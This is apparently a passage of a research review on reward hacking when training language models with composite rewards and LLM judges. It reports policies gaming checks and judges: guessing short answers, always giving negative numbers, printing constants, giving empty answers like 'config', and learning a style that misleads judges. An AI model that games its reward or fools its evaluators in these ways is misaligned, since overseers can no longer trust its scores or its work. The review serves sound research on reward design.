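Any explanation of these two failures must therefore include what the policy could learn quickly. The minimum gives no reward for a correct answer of 201 tokens, and only 0.3% of the untrained model's answers were both correct and short enough. A short guess that is right one time in five was probably the first steady source of reward. GRPO's rescaling undermines the small weight because it restores a small bonus to full size whenever every answer in a group is wrong. Li and colleagues calculated the effect in their three-action model with η = 0. The hard action has the higher expected reward whenever the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the primary one. Under GRPO with ρ = 0.3, the auxiliary weight had to stay below about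 0.21 times the primary one if the hard action was dominant at the start. If the easy action was ahead at the start, even an auxiliary weight one-thousandth of the primary one was too large.

Changing how GRPO computes advantages did not help either. Ichihara and colleagues' method of normalising each term separately reached a pass@4 of 0.217, and removing the division by the standard deviation gave 0.212. Both runs used equal weights, under which guessing already earns the most reward.

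### Negative answers and programs that do nothing

Another setting mimicked a grader bug by giving the bonus to any answer whose final number was negative. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution, so a correct answer rarely earns the bonus. When Qwen3-4B was trained on the equally weighted sum of correctness and the bonus, it gave a negative answer every time and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. With the gate, its pass@4 reached 0.632, about the same as with correctness alone.

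Reweighting did work in this setting, at least for Qwen3-4B. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it reached 0.616, and only 4% of its answers were negative. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.040 with the same weights, and every auxiliary weight that Li and colleagues tried between 0.1 and 0.5 eventually led to almost all of its answers being negative. The larger model did not start out more accurate under the 512-token limit, so initial accuracy cannot explain the difference, though it may have learned to solve the problems faster. A developer could hardly have predicted which model a given weight would work for.

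The damage can also come late, so a shorter experiment could make the equal sum look safe. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the sum kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, and then accuracy fell from about 0.7 to 0.04.

Li and colleagues rewarded programs for passing tests and running quickly. With a speed bonus for finishing within 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do, the equal sum lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350. With a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, pass@4 fell to 0.108, and the smaller model solved no problems because its programs printed a constant without reading the input. With the gate, the larger model stayed within a percentage point of its result from tests-only training in both settings. In one case the gate had the intended effect of a speed bonus, leading the smaller model to replace a slow double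 loop with a faster method.

Results with Llama models are more mixed. For negative answers, they match the results from other models. On the 8-billion-parameter model, pass@4 was 0.075 with the sum and 0.936 with the gate. But with a brevity bonus for answers under 128 tokens, the same model trained on the sum kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, because it learned to reason briefly. Training with the gate reached 0.627, and training on correctness alone reached 0.766. A symmetric rule therefore does not always lead to collapse in a real run, and a brevity bonus can lower accuracy even with a gate.

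### Choosing the anchor

A gate requires someone to decide which term matters most. Li and colleagues automate the choice by training a separate copy of the model on each term alone for 300 steps. They then measure how far each copy has moved from the original model by the reverse KL divergence per token, which is the average log ratio of the trained copy's probability for each token to the original model's, over text the trained copy writes. The term whose copy moved least becomes the anchor. They reason that shortcuts tend to be behaviours the original model almost never showed, so learning one moves the model far from its starting point. Copies trained on the auxiliary term moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the procedure chose correctness in every setting.

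This would be a risky way to choose between a program check and a judge. In the three-action model, a copy that always takes one action has moved by −log of that action's original probability. In the running example, 11% of the original answers were a confident summary that wins false credit on J1, and 2% were a careful fix that passes the tests. If training on each term alone produced a copy that always took the corresponding action, the copy trained on J1 would have moved by 2.2 and the one trained on T by 3.9. The procedure would then make the judged term the anchor, because flattering a judge can be quite ordinary behaviour for a language model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee agreement with the true goal.

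### Changing the weights when the bonus is less extreme

A 200-token limit leaves little room for hard mathematics. *GDPO* reports a milder case, with DeepSeek-R1-7B trained on competition problems using one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the same experiments, a smaller model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped at first. *GDPO* tests whether lowering the weight on length makes the policy optimize for correctness. The table gives results for GRPO on AIME, a difficult competition, with and without a gate that grants the length reward only if the answer is correct.

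| Weight of length reward | Accuracy, no gate | Over the limit, no gate | Accuracy, gate | Over the limit, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 56.5% | 43.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 56.8% | 51.2% |

Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the problems and exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its answers. Without the gate, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often it exceeded the limit. With the gate, each reduction in the weight led to more long answers, as a designer would expect.

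The gain in accuracy was smaller and less consistent. Averaged over five mathematics tests, GRPO with equal weights scored 68.3% both with and without the gate, and at a weight of 0.25 the gate raised the average from 68.8% to 70.6%. At equal weights, combining the gate with *GDPO*'s own method, which normalises each reward separately, gave 57.7% on AIME with only 12.3% of answers over the limit. These experiments support the claim that an easy reward can override the weights. They do not show a collapse in accuracy, because the untrained model averaged 68.0% on the five tests. The comparison also has no run trained on correctness alone, which would show how much the length reward reduced accuracy.

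Some summed rewards reduce hacking. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained models on multiple-choice medical questions. They subtracted one penalty when the reasoning section simply announced the answer and another when the model wrote too much before that section. They report less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with their baselines. By Li and colleagues' argument, this sum is less dangerous because a policy can avoid both penalties while answering correctly, and avoiding them earns no bonus that could offset a wrong answer.

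### When a judge supplies the terms

The easy terms in Li and colleagues' experiments and in *GDPO* were program checks of length, sign or running time, so the results are good evidence that an easy term can take over without any judging error. They apply to judged terms only by analogy, because a judge's approval can become easier to get as the policy learns what the judge accepts.

The worry about sums predates these experiments and arose with learned rewards. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to be both helpful and harmless. They subtracted a reference value from each reward model's score and applied the function log(1/(1 + e^(−x))) before adding the results. Raising a score from −4 to 0 then adds about 3.3 to the total, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02. A very high score on one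 property therefore cannot make up for a bad score on another, and the sum behaves like a logical AND. This protection disappears with yes-or-no terms, because each transformed term still has only two values and GRPO's rescaling produces the same advantages as for a plain sum. When Li and colleagues tried the transformation on Qwen3-4B with the brevity bonus, accuracy was 0.200, against 0.207 for the sum.

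An imperfect judge also changes the effective weights in the combining rule, even though the formula stays the same. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score the judge gives to answers that satisfy it, minus the average for answers that do not. The criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. Suppose the judge in the running example accepts 95% of correct explanations and 45% of wrong ones. The gain is 0.5, so J1's weight of 0.3 rewards true correctness only as much as a weight of 0.15 would with a perfect judge.

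Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain, the obvious correction, can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues used true labels to do this with Mistral-7B as judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. This is partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise. The quality of the judge thus limits how much a better formula can help.

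*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) directly tests the combining rule on judged terms. It trains Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, using the same judge throughout but varying how the verdicts are converted into a reward. A stronger judge then scores the answers for appropriateness, using physician-written criteria that the training reward does not include.

One variant sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave reward for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Suppose there are four criteria of equal weight, and the policy gets one of them, the key medical decision, right 10% of the time and meets each of the others 90% of the time. Under a sum, raising the chance of meeting any one criterion by 10 percentage points adds 0.025 to the expected reward. If all four form one group and are independent, the same increase on an easy criterion adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about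 0.008. On the key decision it adds 0.073, nearly three times as much as under the sum.

The untrained model scored 54.1 on appropriateness. Training on the weighted sum lowered this to 26.0, although the score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Training with the same criteria grouped, their wording unchanged, gave 34.9, and training on a single overall rating of the whole list gave 36.7. Changing the weights left the score at 25.3, and halving the permitted length left it at 27.1. A test on the untrained model's answers suggests why the sum did so badly. Merely naming an item from the checklist raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3.

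This is the best evidence for the view where judges are involved, but it only partly supports it. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so about two thirds of the damage remained. In science, neither grouping the original criteria nor rating them as one list recovered more than 3.2 points. In writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. Judging errors also appear to have grown. After training on the sum, a judge from the training judge's family accepted answers that the stronger judge rejected on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, compared with about a quarter before.

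### What a gate leaves open

Sums are still in use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what an agent will observe, using a judged rubric and a rule-based check, which it calls an "objective anchor", combined at nine to one. If those figures are weights in a sum, a prediction that fails the check can still earn 90% of the maximum reward, which a gate would prevent. In one tool-writing run, a judge gave broken code partial credit, which a gate on the tests would also have prevented.

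A gate does not protect against false credit among answers that pass it. In the running example, false credit for C's wrong explanation raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.8 with or without the gate on T. Under GRPO, the gate even reinforces the mistake more strongly, because reducing D's reward to zero lowers the group's mean and raises C's advantage from +0.14 to +0.39. When every answer in a group passes, the gate multiplies each reward by 1, so the update is the same as for the sum.

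A gate can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If 2% of answers pass the tests, a group of eight contains no passing answer 85% of the time, and all eight then earn zero. Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees that training eventually succeeds, but not that it succeeds soon. Under a summed reward, the policy would still have learned something about explanations in the meantime, if the judge was reliable.

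When a gate rewards a trait only in answers that pass, the trait can still spread to answers that fail. After gated training with the brevity bonus, 70.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers were short, and more than half of those short answers were wrong. The wrong answers earned no reward, but the policy cannot shorten only its correct answers unless it can distinguish them from wrong ones.

The most serious problem arises when the anchor needs a judge, as the key decision in a medical rubric does. A response wrongly credited on the anchor can then earn credit on every other term. In the brevity experiment, the gate's formula gives the gate-trained policy an average reward of 0.385 and the guessing policy 0.207. If a judge had assessed correctness there, and had accepted about 22% of wrong bare guesses but made no other mistakes, guessing would have earned as much as the gate-trained policy. Requiring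 several judged criteria at once does not protect against a trick that works on all of them, as He and colleagues found when self-praise misled their judge under an all-or-nothing rule.

A second learned term can sometimes compensate for a bad anchor. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a program's verdict by the output of a discriminator, a model that estimates how likely it is that a human wrote the answer. In bug fixing, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept edits as small as human ones, whereas training on the tests alone led the policy to rewrite whole functions. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, training on the checker alone taught the policy to exploit the flaw, but with the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Unlike a fixed judge with a written criterion, the discriminator had human solutions to compare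 against and kept learning as the policy changed.

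## The view that the damage falls on what no term measures

The two explanations so far concern terms that the reward contains. A third is that training takes effort away from whatever the reward omits. Suppose the designer in the running example also wants code that colleagues can read. None of the three terms measures readability, so if cryptic code passes the tests slightly more often, training will favour it, even with a perfect judge and a gate on the tests. On this view, the terms that improve as the omitted quality declines may well be exact program checks. Improving the judge or the combining rule helps only if it makes the reward measure the missing quality.

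### A limited budget of effort

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved an early version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the world has several attributes, all of which a person values, and a machine maximises a score that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They showed that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could still trade some of it for a higher score.

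One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. If none can be negative, their total value is highest, at 20, when each is 5. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement sets those two to about 7.1 and the others to 0, for a total of 14.1.

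Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the idea to AI training, building on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort. Their first four axioms are that the quality of an output has at least two dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and that this effort is limited. The fifth is that every tool an agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and some pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output was suitable input for the next.

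The main theorem uses the first four axioms and an assumption that Wang and Huang state separately. They assume that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of all the qualities, with these weights:

measured quality i: λ r_i + (1 − λ) w_i

unmeasured quality i: (1 − λ) w_i

Here w_i is how much the designer values the quality and r_i is its weight in the evaluation. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to goals the agent already shares with the designer. More effort on a quality always improves it, with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that every unmeasured quality then gets no more effort than the designer would choose, and strictly less in the usual case where every quality gets some effort. The total value to the designer is lower than it could have been.

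They divide each weight by w_i to get a distortion index, which measures how strongly the agent's incentives favour a quality relative to its real value. For an unmeasured quality the index is 1 − λ, the lowest possible value. In the following invented example, the designer values three qualities equally at 1, λ is 0.8, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Quality | Weight in the evaluation | Distortion index | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
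|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | 1 | 1.0 | 33% | 49% |
| Correct explanation | 1 | 1.0 | 33% | 49% |
| Readable code | 0 | 0.2 | 33% | 2% |

The total value is 11% below the best possible, although the evaluation measures both of its qualities without error.

To compute the index, a developer needs r, w and λ. Wang and Huang propose differentiating a reward model to get r, asking experts or users for w, and estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The developer also needs a list of every quality that matters, which is harder to obtain. Even with the list, the index has the same value for all omitted qualities, so it cannot predict which of them will suffer most.

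Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so a measured quality with an index above 1 does not necessarily get too much effort, contrary to what Wang and Huang state. If the evaluation weights in the table were 1.5 for tests and 4 for explanations, the indices would be 1.4 and 3.4, but the share of effort spent on passing tests would fall to 14%.

The theorem is sound, but it assumes a limited stock of effort, which is as hard to apply to a policy here as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Wang and Huang accept that work on a measured quality may also improve an unmeasured one, which would reduce the damage, but they expect some damage to remain as long as the links between qualities are imperfect.

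Wang and Huang's result about tools is weaker. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools produce at least 5,050. They prove that the share of dimensions covered by evaluation approaches zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They conclude that reward hacking then grows without bound, but their main theorem establishes only that some loss occurs, not that the loss grows as coverage shrinks. They also conjecture that a capable enough agent would start to degrade the evaluation itself.

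They also argue that one overall score covers only a single dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator. By that standard every composite reward covers one dimension, since training receives only the total. In their formulas, a single score that weighted every quality as the designer does would cause no distortion. Protection depends on whether the score responds to each quality, so a judge's overall rating could protect many qualities that no program checks.

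### Exact checks and empty answers

Instruction following is a good test of this view because programs can check many of a user's constraints but not whether the answer is useful. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark that adds such constraints to ordinary requests. One constraint requires a minimum number of pronouns, and another requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

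In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models, each with and without a reasoning mode, and one Tülu 3 model. The 95,373 training prompts each had one to five constraints, and the reward was the fraction of constraints the answer satisfied. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100. But response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale, on which GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well the answer met the underlying request.

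In one example, a user asked what a Python function does and added that no word could appear more than five times. Before training, the model gave a three-sentence explanation that met the constraint. After training, it answered "config". Another user wanted definitions of four musical forms, in a list that used "!?!?" for bullet points. The trained model printed the names of the four forms with the right bullets but no definitions.

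Awkward constraints can't explain the whole drop in quality, though they might explain some of it, since nobody can write a good recipe without repeating a word. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, but it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts whose constraints the model had satisfied both before and after training.

The quality ratings also came from a judge, so they could be unreliable. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, found a similar collapse by counting words, which needs no judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Pyatkin and colleagues' exact constraints. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer on validation prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and some training answers consisted of empty section headings or one phrase repeated at length.

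Released models show signs of the same trade-off. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the training also covered other tasks. They also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, when asked to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". That answer scored 2.00 for quality, while the model's answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.33.

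No change to the combining rule would have prevented this. "config" satisfies every term in the reward, so it gets full marks under a sum, a minimum or a gate. The checks were also correct, since the answer does not repeat any word more than five times.

### Restoring the missing quality without a judge

Yoon and colleagues looked for a cheap way to put the request back into the reward. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer y, given a request x and constraints c, is proportional to

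p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The factor p(c | y, x) concerns whether the answer meets the constraints, which the programs already check. The factor p(y | x) is the probability of the answer if the user had made the request without constraints. A frozen copy of the model from before training can estimate this probability, which is very low for "config" as a reply to someone who wants a function explained.

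To remedy this, Yoon and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for answers to which the frozen model assigned a higher average log-likelihood per token. This removed the incentive for tiny answers, but the policy learned to score well just as easily with long ones by repeating itself. A language model predicts the next word of a phrase that has been repeated many times with near certainty, so more repetition keeps raising the average. For instance, a 100-token answer with an average of −1.5 reaches about −0.41 if the policy appends 300 repeated tokens that average −0.05 each. Average length more than tripled, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

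The CALIF method sets a lower and an upper limit on an answer's likelihood. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The frozen model then scores both answers as replies to the request alone. The constrained answer's score becomes the lower limit, and the unconstrained answer's score becomes the upper limit. During training, an answer between the limits earns a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. An answer below the lower limit keeps its reward from the checks but gets no bonus, and an answer above the upper limit gets neither.

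| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Exact checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
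| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The policy returned to very short answers without the lower limit. When the upper limit was removed, answers grew longer and quality fell, though less than with the unlimited bonus. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model was a poor substitute for the limits, because at the strength needed to restore quality to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was 23.00, barely above its starting value.

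Across all five model configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64, a little under half the gain from training on checks alone, and left quality at 4.59. The trained models also beat their originals in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 14 of 45 for training on checks alone. But CALIF relies on the original model already answering requests well. An answer that is better and more predictable than the model's own unconstrained answer can exceed the upper limit and receive no reward, so the method is more suited to preserving quality than to teaching it.

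### Adding a judged term to exact checks

Designers could instead have a learned model assess the missing quality. Pyatkin and colleagues had already noticed that training on exact checks led policies to neglect the request, and they tried adding a preference model, a learned model that scores how much people would like an answer. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the preference score, the final reward is

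- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower

They chose 7 because it was close to the preference model's average score. Under this rule, the preference model matters only for answers that have received some reward from the checks. The table compares the results on IFBench, IFEval (an older constraint benchmark) and AlpacaEval 2 (the test of open-ended answers).

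| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Exact checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Exact checks and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixture recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2 but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. The size of the bonus may be one reason. A good preference score adds 1.5 points more to the reward than a poor one. If each satisfied constraint adds 1 to V, an answer with a good preference score that meets two constraints earns 3, while an answer with a poor score that meets three earns 2.5. The policy can then earn more by giving up a constraint for a better preference score.

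Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a similar mixture, in which an answer earned a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfied at least one constraint and a judge rated it above that judge's average. The judge was either the original model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model | Source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Original model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 |
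| Tülu 3 8B | Larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Original model as judge | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

The larger judge gave the best response quality for both models, and for Qwen3-4B even the original model as judge beat CALIF. Part of this advantage comes from the training judges using the same rating instructions as the final evaluation. CALIF satisfied more constraints for both models and, across all 11 measures, came first on 10 for Tülu 3 and 7 for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-4B, the larger judge also led slightly on He and colleagues' AdvancedIF benchmark, with 46.93% of answers meeting every criterion against 46.19%, but this gap is well within the variation between evaluation runs.

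A judge can help even when it is far from perfect. Goldstein and colleagues built a reward for drafting documents in which most of the weight fell on judged requirements about what each section must contain. Their judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.73 (a measure that combines missed and false approvals, where 1 is perfect). Yet the model whose answers had shrunk to 18 words under exact checks did not collapse under this reward. Training also avoided collapse on a version of the task with prompts and constraints closer in style to those of Pyatkin and colleagues, although the topics still differed. On AdvancedIF, the score fell by 1.8 points with exact checks and rose by 0.9 with the judged reward. Because the gain is small, the experiment is better evidence that judging content prevents empty answers than that it helps the model learn to write good ones.

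One prompt in *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and a policy can pass the check by printing the word "title" in such brackets. Guo and colleagues built a set of trap prompts of this kind and kept it out of training. When scripts alone supplied the reward, as many as 65.74% of answers to the traps showed a known trick. Adding a judge that had to confirm that each answer fulfilled the intent of the request reduced the rate from 14.53% to 7.60% in their main comparison. The traps detect only tricks that Guo and colleagues had anticipated, so a policy that had learned to mislead the judge could have gone unnoticed.

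### Whether exact checks are easier to repair

In these experiments the exact check was the easiest term to exploit, and learned models limited the damage. This counts against singling out judged terms as the weak point of a composite reward. The results fit well with the broader claim that training inflates whichever term is easiest to exploit. But the reward in the runs that collapsed contained no judged terms, so those runs cannot show which kind of term a policy would exploit if it had a choice. The mixtures contained both kinds, but neither Yoon and colleagues nor Pyatkin and colleagues report how much false credit the learned model gave as training went on.

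Defenders of the original claim can reply that developers can repair a programmatic term more easily than a judged one. A program's code specifies exactly what it examines, so a developer can work out what it overlooks and close the loophole. A learned judge has no such code, so nobody can list its errors in advance.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of such repairs. Ray wrote a deliberately careless maths checker that accepted the first number anywhere in an answer, and it approved 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to 0. The zero applies only to the cases Ray generated, and Ray warns that stricter checks can also reject valid answers.

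Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, closed a loophole in actual training. The model had to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The original checker tested only whether the rule gave every train the right direction, so the model could list the eastbound trains by name instead. The stricter checker renamed the trains before testing the rule, so a real rule still passed but a list of names failed. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker. With the original checker, a gap opened between its score and the score on renamed trains, and it kept widening. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

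Developers can sometimes locate a faulty check before training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming tasks with about three unit tests each, few enough that some wrong programs pass. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward failing programs (rank correlation 0.80). Zhang's audit confirmed that nearly half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were wrong. The other failures were artefacts of the tests.

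Even so, the share of rewards that went to such programs did not grow over 400 steps. Training on the larger test set instead improved performance on new tasks by only 0.20 percentage points, and Zhang's analysis put the plausible advantage at no more than 0.75 points. A faulty check therefore does not always lead to growing exploitation. One possible reason is that each gap in these tests helped a wrong program on only one task, whereas a habit such as giving empty answers earns reward on thousands of prompts. The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

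The reply works best for loopholes like these, where the program misjudges what it is meant to check. "config" is a harder case because the word count was correct, but nothing required the answer to explain the function. Adding a minimum length may not be enough. Pyatkin and colleagues show a trained model's answer to a prompt that asked for the most profitable price for a pot of flowers, in at least 972 words and with certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold and left the problem unsolved. A program could have checked the price, but it could not check an explanation of an arbitrary function in the same way. Requests like that need a learned model as a judge, which can introduce errors of its own, such as giving more credit for mentioning the items in a rubric than for getting them right.

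## Does a stronger judge stop the shift?

A better judge might avoid the mistake of giving credit for merely mentioning an item. If such mistakes cause the damage, replacing only the judge with a better one should prevent it. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI ran this comparison on medical and science questions in May 2026.

### One recipe with two judges

They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts in one pair of runs and 19,806 science prompts in another. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. In each field, one run used gpt-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other training settings identical. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the reference panel on 92% of criteria in both fields, while gpt-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

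Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per field. The table shows the exploitation rate, the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Field | With gpt-4o-mini | With GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

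Some false credit would appear even if the policy learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. Before training, the panel accepted about 25% of the medical criteria by weight. gpt-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%, so it would have credited about 28%. About 37% of those credits would have been false, close to the 39% observed at the first checkpoint. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 18%, in the middle of its observed range. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from other prompts and a majority vote. Still, they suggest that in medicine the stronger judge's false credits were mostly its ordinary mistakes, whereas the weaker judge's rate climbed far above its starting level. In science the calculation gives 43% for gpt-4o-mini and 17% for GPT-OSS-120B, and the observed rates were higher for both.

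The false-credit rate under gpt-4o-mini may have risen because sound gains slowed, even if the policy found false credit no faster. Suppose 100 criteria are newly credited at an early checkpoint, 39 of them falsely. If later checkpoints still add 39 false credits but only 21 sound ones, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. The panel's scores suggest that sound gains did run out. In the medical run with gpt-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. So training with the weak judge improved the policy during the first half of the run, but after that did little except raise the judge's own score.

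Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses different rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader. Training with gpt-4o-mini as the judge raised the score from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, but the policy lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

More capable policies did not exploit the weak judge more. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, however.

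The remaining 15–28% under the stronger judge is harder to interpret, because when that judge and the panel disagree, the panel may sometimes be wrong. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80.2 and 80.1 out of 100 against the panel's range of 79.4 to 81.3. (gpt-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.) Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but the difference between the two judges is large and appears in both fields.

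### Stronger judges in other experiments

School maths problems need no reference judge, because a program can compare each final answer with the known one. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used such problems to train two small policies against judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The judge's score was the whole reward, and the program only measured accuracy. Wang set each threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. The table gives results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters and began at 33% accuracy.

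| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted, steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within the Qwen family, each larger judge was harder to fool. Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). But size was a poor guide across families. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B are similar in size and began with almost the same false acceptance rate, but they ended 13 points apart.

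The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, prevented a decline in accuracy but did not detectably improve either policy, whereas a reward based on the correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. The incorrect solutions that the judge accepted looked ordinary. In one, the policy worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41. All of these judges answered in a single word without reasoning first, and the largest had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much stronger judges.

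Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges that reason before giving a score. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of various sizes to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's scores, trained policies against these judges, and then had GPT-OSS-120B evaluate the policies. When the judges gave a score directly, every policy eventually earned high rewards in training while its evaluation scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric written by GPT-OSS-120B did not prevent it either, although the rubric brought the judge's scores closer to those of GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test set.

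When the judges reasoned before scoring, the evaluation scores kept rising. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned a style that misled GPT-OSS-120B itself without doing what the user had asked. The style also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared answers for the Arena-Hard benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing part and placed above Gemini 2.5.

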